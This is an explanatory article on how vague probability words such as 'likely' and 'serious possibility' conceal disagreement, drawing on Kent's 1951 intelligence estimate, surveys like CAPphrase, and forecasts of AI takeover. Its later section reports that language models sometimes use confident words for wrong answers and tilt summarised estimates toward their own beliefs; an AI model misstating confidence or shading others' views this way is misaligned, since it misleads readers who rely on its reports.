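# How vague words hide disagreement in forecasts of AI risk

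## What a forecast says and where words can blur it

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that states how likely something is, such as "likely", "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". Much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) uses such phrases, and people who use the same one can hold very different beliefs without noticing. US intelligence analysts met this problem in 1951. On 20 March they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement for the President and other senior readers. It addressed how likely the Soviet bloc was to invade Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The CIA's declassified briefing paper *YUGOSLAVIA* reproduces the conclusion. The analysts could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but they judged from the military and propaganda preparations of the Soviet satellite states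 that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent, a historian from Yale, was then deputy head of the office that produced the estimates. He went on to run it from 1952 to 1967, as Donald Steury recounts in the introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay he wrote almost fourteen years into the job, Kent recalled that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds its writers had in mind. Kent said that his own were around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that had worked over the text, all of whom had agreed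 to the sentence. The lowest odds any of them had in mind were about 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20.

Kent and a fellow member, the lawyer Max Foster, found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the Board had worked on the text together. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether his colleagues had been passing judgements for five months "with no real agreement at all". He and Foster responded by drawing up a table that assigned fixed odds to a few words. The story is one man's recollection of an informal poll of a small group, so the exact figures may not be reliable. They matter less than the disagreement. Some members thought an attack more likely than not, others thought the opposite, and both groups accepted the same wording.

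The phrase stayed in use after the discovery. On 3 May, weeks after the chairman had asked his question, every member of the interagency committee that approved estimates concurred in a follow-up, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951). It repeated "serious possibility" and said that recent developments gave the conclusion "added emphasis". Readers could only guess whether that meant a higher probability. No attack came in 1951, but that doesn't show which Board members had been right, since an event with an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five. In January 1952 the analysts took up the question again in *Probable Developments in Yugoslavia and the Likelihood of Attack Upon Yugoslavia* (1952), which looked ahead through 1952.

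### How likely, by when, and what event

A complete forecast specifies an event, a date by which it would happen, and its likelihood. The Yugoslav estimate was fairly clear about the first two. The event was an attack on Yugoslavia by satellite forces with "unofficial" Soviet help, and the date was 1951. Only the likelihood was vague, and readings of it ranged from 20% to 80%.

Forecasts about AI are often vague in all three places, as in "AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon". "Probably" can mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain, and psychologists have measured how widely readers differ over such words. "Soon" might mean before the next election or within the lifetime of a child born today. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme"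 and "existential" without distinguishing between them. They also separate two routes to disaster that the verb "cause" can cover. In one, people misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon, or have accidents with it. In the other, an AI system pursues its own goals against human interests.

One person may think it 90% likely that criminals using AI will kill ten thousand people within the next thirty years. Another may think it 55% likely that a machine beyond human control will kill everybody within five years. Both can agree with the same vague statement about AI risk, even though their forecasts are very different.

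Replacing "probably" with a number makes only one part of a forecast precise. The usual number for AI risk is P(doom), short for "probability of doom", a term that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes as "suddenly mainstream". The term specifies no date, and speakers use it for different events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the collapse of civilisation. The probability of at least one of these outcomes cannot be lower than the probability of extinction alone, so somebody who gives 20% for the former and somebody who gives 4% for the latter may agree completely.

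Even when a forecaster gives a date, people who repeat the forecast may drop or change it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put this at ">10% within the next decade". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten years, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* dropped them. The CBS headline also put "could" inside the forecast, so read strictly it gives the chance that AI is able to kill all humans, rather than the chance that it will. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger exactly but a few lines later restated his forecast as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030".

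If the risk is the same every year, that slip more than doubles it, even though the stated figure stays at 10%. Call the yearly risk r. A 10% chance over ten years means that 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.10, so r is about 1%, and the chance over the four years to 2030 is only about 4%. A 10% chance by 2030 would instead imply a chance of about 23% over the decade.

A forecast may also rest on a condition, and conditions are easily lost. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made two forecasts at the 2026 Hinton Lectures. He saw "a very real possibility — maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) would stop his listeners from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage. Separately, he put an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build as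 fast and as easily as they can, and to this he attached no date. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, quotes both remarks, yet the article opens with coin-toss odds of a takeover "over the next year or so". The likelihood comes from one forecast and the date from the other, and the condition is gone. Because Christiano had given figures, a careful reader can at least catch the error. (His "very real possibility" was 20%; Kent's "serious possibility" had been 65%.)

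*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear, but that otherwise its precision can hide large differences between assessments.

### Terms for beliefs and dates

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so the figures in this debate are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that express how strongly a person believes something will happen. Elicitation is the process of obtaining such a belief from someone. An elicitation format is the form the answer must take, such as a scale of words, a percentage, odds, a range, or a full distribution over the possible answers.

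The number in a forecast can express different things. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If asked how likely a star is on the next roll, you could reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. If asked how confident the evidence allows you to be that a star will come up, you would say 1/6, because you know of only one star among six faces. If asked how plausible a star is, you would say 4/6, because the three hidden faces might all have stars. Lohn worries that experts asked for a P(doom) may be answering any of these questions. Even the 1/3 answer assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and someone who gave each hidden face an even chance of a star would say 5/12. Forecasts of AI risk also depend on such assumptions, because most of the relevant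 facts are unknown.

The median, mean and mode each summarize a set of answers or a spread of belief. The median is the middle value, with half of the answers (or half of the probability) on either side. The mean is the average, and the mode is the most probable value. If five people put the risk of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is about 17%, because the 60% answer pulls up the average.

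The gap can be even wider for dates, and it can arise within a single person's forecast. A forecaster might give some AI milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2030, 25% in 2035, 25% in 2045 and 20% in 2100. The mode is 2030, the median is 2035 and the mean is 2049. If asked simply when the milestone will come, this forecaster could honestly give any of the three years.

### Apparent consensus and merely verbal disputes

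Kent found an apparent consensus on his Board. Its members had agreed on wording, but their estimates differed enough to matter. Similarly, two advisers might both sign the sentence "extinction from AI this century is unlikely" even though one puts the probability at 0.1% and the other at 20%.

A merely verbal dispute is the reverse, in which people choose different words but hold much the same estimate. Two advisers could both put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 15% and still argue for an hour because one calls it "a serious possibility" and the other calls it "unlikely".

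Philosophers have worked mostly on the second kind of confusion. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in it. Its leading example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel but disagree about what "go round" means, and once they settle that, they have nothing left to argue about.

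Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, complains that philosophers have largely ignored merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same words but mean different things by them. Arne Naess did write a chapter on it, reprinted in his selected works as *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement* (2005). In one of Koch's examples, two prime ministers agree that events in a third country "demand a strong signal", but one means economic benefits and the other means sanctions. In another, two researchers agree to meet "biweekly". Susan means every other week, but Fred, who books the rooms, thinks they agreed to meet twice a week.

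Koch's definition requires a misunderstanding, in which the hearer thinks the speaker asserted something that the speaker did not assert. Apparent consensus is a little broader, because it can arise without a misunderstanding. The two advisers who signed "unlikely" might both take the word to mean "less than an even chance". They would then really agree, but on a claim so weak that it leaves open everything they would want to argue about. Defining "unlikely" would clear up a misunderstanding, but it would not help these two advisers, who already understand the word the same way.

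Koch also explains that false agreement is the harder of the two to catch because people who believe they agree act without asking anything further, while those who believe they disagree stop to talk and have a fair chance of finding that they differ only in their words. Fred and Susan learn of their mistake when Susan fails to turn up. Koch does not claim that false agreements do more harm overall, which is an empirical question. Kent's story fits the pattern closely, since the Board had no reason to question its own wording and the inquiry began only when an outsider asked a question.

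### Why the difference matters

The figures of 0.1% and 20% are close to real ones. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks examining one another's arguments. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median member of the concerned group put it at 20%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Both figures count as "unlikely" in ordinary English. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told a newspaper that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative" (quoted in Swoboda et al.). A reader could not tell whether she meant one in twenty or one in a million.

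The two figures support different policies because a risk is worth spending on roughly in proportion to its probability. The expected loss from an event E is its probability times the average loss if it happens: E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]. With more than eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction comes to about eight million expected deaths, and a 20% chance to more than 1.6 billion. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses this arithmetic to argue that mathematicians should work on AI safety: if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That reduction sounds much more feasible to someone who puts the risk at 20%, for whom it would remove one part in two hundred, than to someone who puts it at 0.1%, for whom it would have to remove the entire risk.

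The probability of doom also affects how much it is worth paying to prevent it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much a social planner would pay to reduce that probability to zero. Under a simple expected-loss rule, the planner would pay 200 times as much at 20% as at 0.1%, so an international treaty to slow AI development might seem worthwhile at the higher figure but not at the lower one. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than he intends.

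A probability does not determine a policy. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the chief executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of roughly 10–25%, yet they have gone on building AI. Some of the sceptics in Rosenberg's study thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. But if two advisers sign the same sentence when one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 20%, they cannot argue about what follows from their estimates, because they do not know that the estimates differ.

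Lohn suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the disagreement over AI risk. They can hardly account for all of it, since participants in Rosenberg's study gave numerical forecasts for an event with a written definition and a date, and their final forecasts still differed by more than a factor of 100.

Kent's chairman exposed one hidden difference by asking, "What kind of odds did you have in mind?" That question covers the likelihood but not the date or the event, and people's answers may depend on how the asker frames it. The practical problem is to find out which ways of asking reveal such differences, and which let people keep agreeing on a sentence while meaning different things by it.

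## How many numbers one probability word can cover

Kent polled a small group of colleagues about a single phrase. Researchers have since asked thousands of people about dozens of phrases and have repeatedly found the same kind of disagreement, though its size depends on the word. The average meaning readers give a word is fairly consistent across studies, but individual readers can differ widely from that average and from one another.

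### Ways to measure what a word means

The simplest way to measure what a probability word means to people is to ask them for a single best number. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) had 188 people assign a probability to each of 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11. If the two were symmetric around 0.5, "quite unlikely" would have come out at 0.21.

A single number is quick to collect, but it hides how vague the word is to the respondent. Kent thought that "possible" could cover anything from 10% to 90%. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, points out that his survey for the CIA would have recorded this range as its midpoint, 50%. It would have recorded the same number for someone who thought the word meant an even chance. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a lower and an upper bound, but bounds imply that every number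 inside them fits the word equally well and that no number outside them fits at all.

Another method, which uses no numbers, is to show people two phrases and ask which conveys the higher probability. People's choices rank the phrases but don't directly show how far apart they are.

The most detailed method is the membership function, which records how well each probability fits a word for one person. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tested it in two experiments. The function, usually written μ(p), is 0 for a probability p that the word does not describe at all and 1 for a probability that it definitely describes. Values in between mean that the word fits to some degree. Here are invented functions for two people, Ana and Ben, and the word "unlikely":

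| Probability of the event | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "unlikely" fits, for Ana | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| How well "unlikely" fits, for Ben | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to more than 1, which is fine because the entries are degrees of fit, not probabilities. If a researcher asked for a single best number, Ana and Ben would both say 20% and would seem to agree. But Ben is willing to call a 1% risk "unlikely", whereas Ana would use a different term, perhaps "almost impossible". If Ben writes that a disaster is unlikely and means 1%, Ana will not consider that reading.

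A researcher can obtain such a function directly, by asking how well each percentage fits the word, or indirectly, by showing two percentages and asking which fits better and by how much. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared one method of each kind, since a word might look more or less vague depending on the procedure. Both methods require many judgements per word. At eleven percentages per word, a list of 19 phrases would require 209 ratings from each person, which is probably why the largest surveys have used single numbers instead.

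### The CIA's survey of analysts and policy staff

Wark's survey, which the CIA declassified in 1994, covered both the people who wrote intelligence reports and some of the people who read them. He received answers from 240 analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions. For each one, they could mark the chances in 100, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. The policy officers answered a simplified version.

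Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most frequent answer and fewer than 20% marked "Not Applicable". Sixteen of the 41 expressions met both conditions, including "likely". The analysts' most frequent answer for "likely" was 70, and 83% of them answered between 60 and 80. Agreement was about as strong for "unlikely", with a most frequent answer of 20 and 80% of analysts within 10 points of it.

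Neither analysts nor policy officers agreed among themselves on a number for "possibly". The most common answer was 50, but only 53% of analysts and 51% of policy officers came within 10 points of it. Analysts agreed slightly less on "serious possibility", the phrase from the 1951 estimate. Their most common answer was 60, and 49% of them answered between 50 and 70. Their answers also had two peaks, which suggests that the phrase had two common meanings among them. Policy officers most often chose 70, and 55% of them came within 10 points of it.

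The 20-point window makes these shares look better than they are. It covers three of the eleven possible answers, so about 27% of analysts would have landed in it by picking at random. Even for "likely", which clearly passed Wark's test, about one in six analysts had in mind a number below 60 or above 80.

Policy officers tended to give lower numbers than analysts. For "highly likely", the policy officers' most frequent answer was 80 and the analysts' was 90. "Serious possibility" was an exception, with policy officers' most frequent answer higher than analysts'. In 1951, by contrast, the State Department's staff took that phrase to mean a much lower probability than Kent did. Readers may therefore take a phrase to mean a higher or lower probability than the writer intended, so a writer cannot correct for this by always choosing a slightly stronger word.

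The survey also included a few expressions of quantity and time. Only 7% of respondents thought "next few years" could not be defined, but the rest were split between two to three years, two to four, and two to five.

Wark acknowledged weaknesses in the survey. Offices handed out the questionnaire informally, so supervisors or colleagues may have influenced some answers. People who objected to putting numbers on words probably did not return it. Both problems would tend to make agreement look greater than it was, because colleagues who discussed the questions would give more similar answers, and the survey would miss people who thought the words had no numerical meaning.

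### CAPphrase: five thousand people and nineteen phrases

The largest open collection of such judgements is CAPphrase (Comparative and Absolute Probability phrase dataset), which the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski built from an online quiz. As Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase* (2026), people first compared ten pairs of phrases and then gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases, in random order. The released data contain about 150,000 comparisons and estimates from 5,174 people.

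Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the numbers from the full data. The table shows the results for eight of the phrases. A tenth of people answered at or below the lower figure in the third column, and a tenth at or above the upper one. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

| Phrase | Median | 10th to 90th percentile | Standard deviation |
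|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 6.0 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 12.4 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | 18.2 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

"Realistic possibility" varied most, with a standard deviation twice that of "likely". "Could happen", "might happen" and "may happen" came next, each with a median of 40%. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, notes that British officials define "realistic possibility" as 40–50%, below the public's median. The phrases with the widest spread all describe an event as possible. Perhaps some people read them as meaning only that the event cannot be ruled out, and others as a warning to take it seriously.

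The percentiles are a safer guide here than the standard deviations, because a few people misreading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely" can inflate the standard deviation of a phrase near the end of the scale. Kucharski removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average in his own analysis to exclude likely misreadings, but Thimons's table includes every answer.

Measuring the ranges in percentage points also makes the words for small risks look more precise than they are. The ranges for "unlikely" (5% to 30%) and "likely" (60% to 85%) are both 25 points wide, but the top of the range is six times the bottom for "unlikely" and only about 1.4 times the bottom for "likely". For "highly unlikely", the top is twenty times the bottom. Under the expected-loss rule, two people who both call a disaster "highly unlikely" could therefore differ twentyfold in what they would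 pay to prevent it.

The true differences may be even larger. The data file from TidyTuesday's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) stores each answer as a whole number, so it has no values between 0 and 1%. If one person thinks "almost no chance" means one in ten thousand and another thinks it means one in two hundred, their answers are either recorded as the same number or rounded in different directions. The CIA's questionnaire was coarser, with 10% as its lowest answer above zero. Neither survey could have distinguished the typical sceptic in Rosenberg's study, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12%, from someone who put it at a tenth of that.

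CAPphrase also shows how often people contradict themselves, because each person both compared phrases and put numbers on them. For example, someone might rank "probable" above "likely" and then give "likely" the higher number. The AI model Claude Fable 5 counted these cases in an analysis with the same title, *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), which it produced on its own and which displays its code. When a person's two numbers were less than 5 points apart, the earlier choice matched them 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match rose to 99% when the numbers were more than 40 points apart.

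People very reliably distinguish probability words that are far apart in meaning, but not ones that are close. In direct comparisons, they judged "likely" to mean a higher chance than "probable" 53% of the time, close to a coin toss. A writer who switches from one to the other to signal a small change in the odds will probably not convey that change.

The same analysis built a scale from the comparisons alone, without the numbers. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each phrase a strength s and assumes that people choose phrase A over phrase B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). The strengths put the phrases in almost the same order as the medians did, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean identical orders. As a group, then, people agree about which phrases are stronger, even though they disagree about the numbers.

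People's backgrounds do little to predict the numbers they give. Kucharski estimated how answers varied with age, education, country and language background, after adjusting for the phrase and its place in the list. Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as the British, which would turn 60% into about 62%. People aged 55 to 64 gave numbers about 0.97 times as high as people aged 35 to 44. There was also some trend with education, but differences of this size cannot explain why one reader takes "realistic possibility" as 25% and another as 80%.

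The quiz takers were volunteers. Of these, 77% were native English speakers, and most of those who gave a country were from Britain or the United States. Demographics might matter more in a more varied sample. Thimons suspects that many of the volunteers encounter probability words in their work, which could make them more consistent than the general public. They also judged the phrases outside any sentence, and context can change the numbers people assign.

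### Stable averages and scattered readers

The older studies were much smaller, but there are many of them. In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. They calculated a weighted average for each of the 35 expressions covered by at least four articles. The averages ran from about 7% for "impossible" to about 95% for "definite" and were spaced fairly evenly. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people across studies share a common understanding of these expressions.

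Surveys of "likely" partly support that. The CIA's analysts most often chose 70. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75%. Britons in YouGov's *How likely is likely?* rated it 6.65 out of 10 on average, and the median in CAPphrase was 75%. These groups answered in different years and on different scales, but their typical answers were within about 10 points of one another.

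For 29 of the 35 expressions, Vogel and colleagues found that even the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Some of this variation probably comes from mixing studies that presented the words alone with studies that set them in a medical or financial context. Vogel and colleagues also cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants, who put 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

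A survey can estimate an average precisely even when individuals disagree widely. In CAPphrase, 5,174 people gave "realistic possibility" an average probability of 57%, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points. The standard error, which measures how precisely the survey estimates that average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, or about 0.3 points. Yet one person in ten gave 25% or less, and one in ten gave 80% or more. Surveying more people would make the average more precise but would not narrow this spread.

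In a conversation, the gap between the two people's numbers is what matters. For two people picked at random from a large group, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared difference) is √2 times the standard deviation, or about 15 percentage points for "likely" and 29 for "realistic possibility".

A writer can use a table of averages to estimate roughly how a large audience will interpret "likely", but a reader can't use it to work out what one particular scientist meant by calling an AI catastrophe "unlikely". The reader has to ask the scientist. The answer should be informative, because Vogel and colleagues report that individuals use their own probability words fairly consistently. Much of the spread in the numbers people assign to a word seems to come from lasting differences in how they use it, and less from people picking numbers carelessly.

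The average reading of a probability word can be one that hardly anybody holds, and "possible" is the standard example. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier research that people use and understand the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In some studies the answers form two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%, so the average falls between them.

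### Why people do not notice

People mostly don't know how widely readings of a probability word vary, so they don't know to ask what a speaker meant. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked doctors to give, for each phrase, a range of numbers that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. Averaged over 14 phrases, the ranges contained less than 65% of those interpretations. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson repeated the exercise with auditors in 1994, using 23 phrases, and the auditors' 90% ranges contained only 56% of their colleagues' readings.

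The doctors expected their colleagues to read the phrases somewhat differently, but they badly underestimated how much. Some of this may be ordinary overconfidence, since people also set their ranges too narrowly when they estimate many other things. The doctors shared a profession and training, and they used the phrases at work. People from different fields, such as machine learning and economics, have less reason to expect a shared vocabulary when they discuss AI risk.

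Everyday use rarely corrects the mistake. People agree on the order of the phrases, ranking "likely" above "unlikely", so they seldom hear one used in a way that sounds wrong. Outcomes don't help much either. If a doctor says a treatment will probably work and it does, a patient who took "probably" to mean 60% and one who took it to mean 90% will both feel they understood correctly. Only a long series of similar cases would show the difference, and there can be no such series for human extinction.

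### Language models as readers of probability words

People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft and summarise forecasts. A forecaster's probability word may therefore reach readers through a model. This raises the questions of which number a model gives when asked what a word means, and how likely an event actually is when a model itself uses the word.

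In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression. They compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. As a group, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was over "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models also disagreed most with one another about this word.

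The models gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words too, including "unlikely" and "improbable". Petridis and colleagues checked whether opposites add up to 100, as they would if "unlikely" were the exact mirror image of "likely". They calculated

D = μ(word) + μ(opposite) − 100,

where μ now stands for the average number given to a word and not for a membership function. For "likely" and "unlikely", D was about −4 for the models and −15 for people. People take "unlikely" to be more extreme than a mirror image of "likely" would be, and the models do so much less.

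How large that difference looks depends on which group of people one chooses. In CAPphrase, the average was 72.6 for "likely" and 19.0 for "unlikely", so D is about −8, roughly halfway between the models and the older studies. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), which summarises work by Mayank Kejriwal, reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean 80% while people take it to mean 65%. Using CAPphrase's median of 75% for people instead shrinks that gap from 15 points to 5.

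When Petridis and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, most models became more consistent with themselves, but the differences between models grew. Someone who asks one model the same question several times may get nearly the same number each time and conclude that the word has a settled meaning, even though another model would consistently give a different number.

In a further test, each model received a number, chose a word to describe it, and then, in a separate query, gave the number that the word stood for. Most models gave a number close to the original. A few did no better than chance, so if one of them put a forecast into words and later converted it back, the result could be almost any number. The test included both small models and large ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the strongest models did well.

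The answers to the second question, about the words that models choose for themselves, are less reassuring. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 expressions with the average number that people attach to each. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions in mathematics, science and medicine and say in words how sure they were. If the models used the words as people do, the table's numbers should help to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The numbers did this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school-level mathematics problems, they did worse than chance because GPT-4o tended to use more confident words for its wrong answers.

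Duan and colleagues trace much of the mismatch to words such as "possible", which the models often attach to answers with much less uncertainty than people would assume. Petridis and colleagues, using a different method, also found that "possible" is a stronger word for models than for people. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that their choice of uncertainty words changed with the subject and the course of the conversation. The gap between the models' expressed confidence and their accuracy reached 44% in the worst case.

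Suppose a forecaster writes that an AI takeover this century is "possible", meaning a 10% chance. A model that interprets the word as about 50% might summarise the forecast as "the chances are about even". Nearly everyone reads "about even" as 50%, so the summary would be clearer than the original but would overstate the forecaster's probability by a factor of five.

A model's own opinions can add to the error. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Belem and colleagues, in which models estimated from a speaker's words how probable the speaker thought a statement was. The models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement than when they believed it was false. People make this mistake too, but to a much smaller degree. A model summarising several experts' views on AI risk may therefore shift their estimates towards its own view, even if it copies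 all their probability words correctly.

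## What moves the number a reader attaches to a word

The volunteers in Kucharski's quiz put a number on "unlikely" without knowing which event it described. Readers of a real forecast do know, and this seems to make them disagree more about what the word means. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) cites two studies, one of political forecasters and one of students, in which people differed more over most expressions when they read them in a specific context than when they read them alone. Each reader's own beliefs about how common an event is and how bad it would be affect the number they attach to the word.

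### How common the event is

A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in general. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested whether an event's base rate changes how people interpret words describing its probability. In their first experiment, they asked professional weather forecasters what "chance" meant in medical statements. The US National Weather Service required its forecasters to use "chance" for rain probabilities of 30% to 50%, so the word had a fixed meaning for them at work. When it described how likely it was that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken, which is very common, the forecasters took it to mean 39% on average. When it described how likely a flu shot was to have life-threatening effects, which are rare, they took it to mean 18%.

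The two statements differ in severity as well as base rate. People tend to attach a higher number to a word when it describes a worse outcome, so the difference in severity probably narrowed the gap between the two readings.

In the second experiment, students judged forecasts that were matched in content except for the event's base rate (its probability before the forecast, as rated by a separate group). The base rate strongly affected how students interpreted neutral words such as "possible" and high-probability words such as "usually", but it had much less effect on low-probability words such as "rarely". Their answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. Wallsten and Budescu report that, in research of this kind, people took "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October.

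This is partly reasonable. A reader who knows only that "probable" covers a range of numbers can use the season to guess where in that range the forecaster's number falls. But the forecaster presumably considered the season before choosing the word, so a reader who lowers the number because snow is rare in October may be counting that fact twice.

### How bad the event is

Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe an experiment that Weber and Hilton (1990) reported in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*. People read that a doctor had used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, then said what probability they thought the doctor had in mind. On average, they gave higher numbers for more severe conditions. Serious illnesses are generally rarer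 than mild ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of severity and base rate. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained. In a 1991 study by Sutherland and colleagues, however, cancer patients interpreted descriptions of the side effects of blood transfusion much the same way whether the side effect was illness or death.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, compared deafness and insomnia, which were about equally common in France. They asked 810 adults to imagine that their family doctor had said they would "possibly" develop each one soon. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, which gave a membership function for each person. The best-fitting percentage averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

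Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected that patients hear "possibly" as tact when the news is bad. They asked participants whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or to break the news gently. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. Participants who chose tact also gave higher probabilities, averaging 74% for deafness, compared with 55% among those who chose uncertainty. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the severity effect disappeared, with averages of 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

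These results fit the explanation well but don't prove it, because the researchers did not assign people to interpret the wording as tact or as uncertainty. Someone who already took the doctor to mean a high probability might have explained the mild wording as tact afterwards. The effect was also small compared with the differences between individuals. It raised the average by 8 percentage points, while the standard deviation of answers was over 30 points.

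Tact can also lower the number if the listener takes a tactful phrase literally. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, describe an experiment in which people had to tell a friend that the friend's stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to say "a small probability" than those who only wanted to inform. In conversations like this, listeners can conclude that worse events are less probable than milder ones.

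### Whether a phrase affirms or denies the event

"A small chance" and "unlikely" can both describe a probability of 10%, but they draw attention to different outcomes. Teigen (2025), a psychologist who has studied such phrases since the 1980s, calls this property "directionality". Positive phrases such as "a chance" and "a possibility" emphasise that the event may happen, while negative ones such as "a doubt" and "an uncertainty" emphasise that it may not. Someone who says "there is a small chance of a flood" will naturally go on to explain what might cause one, but after saying "a flood is unlikely" they will explain why the defences should hold.

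A phrase's direction, positive or negative, can change decisions even when the probability readers attach to it favors the opposite choice. In one study that Dhami and Mandel review, people were more willing to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative one did, even though they attached a lower probability to the positive phrase. In another, people took more precautions against a climate-related danger when a positive phrase described its chance of happening, so they also acted more often when they didn't need to.

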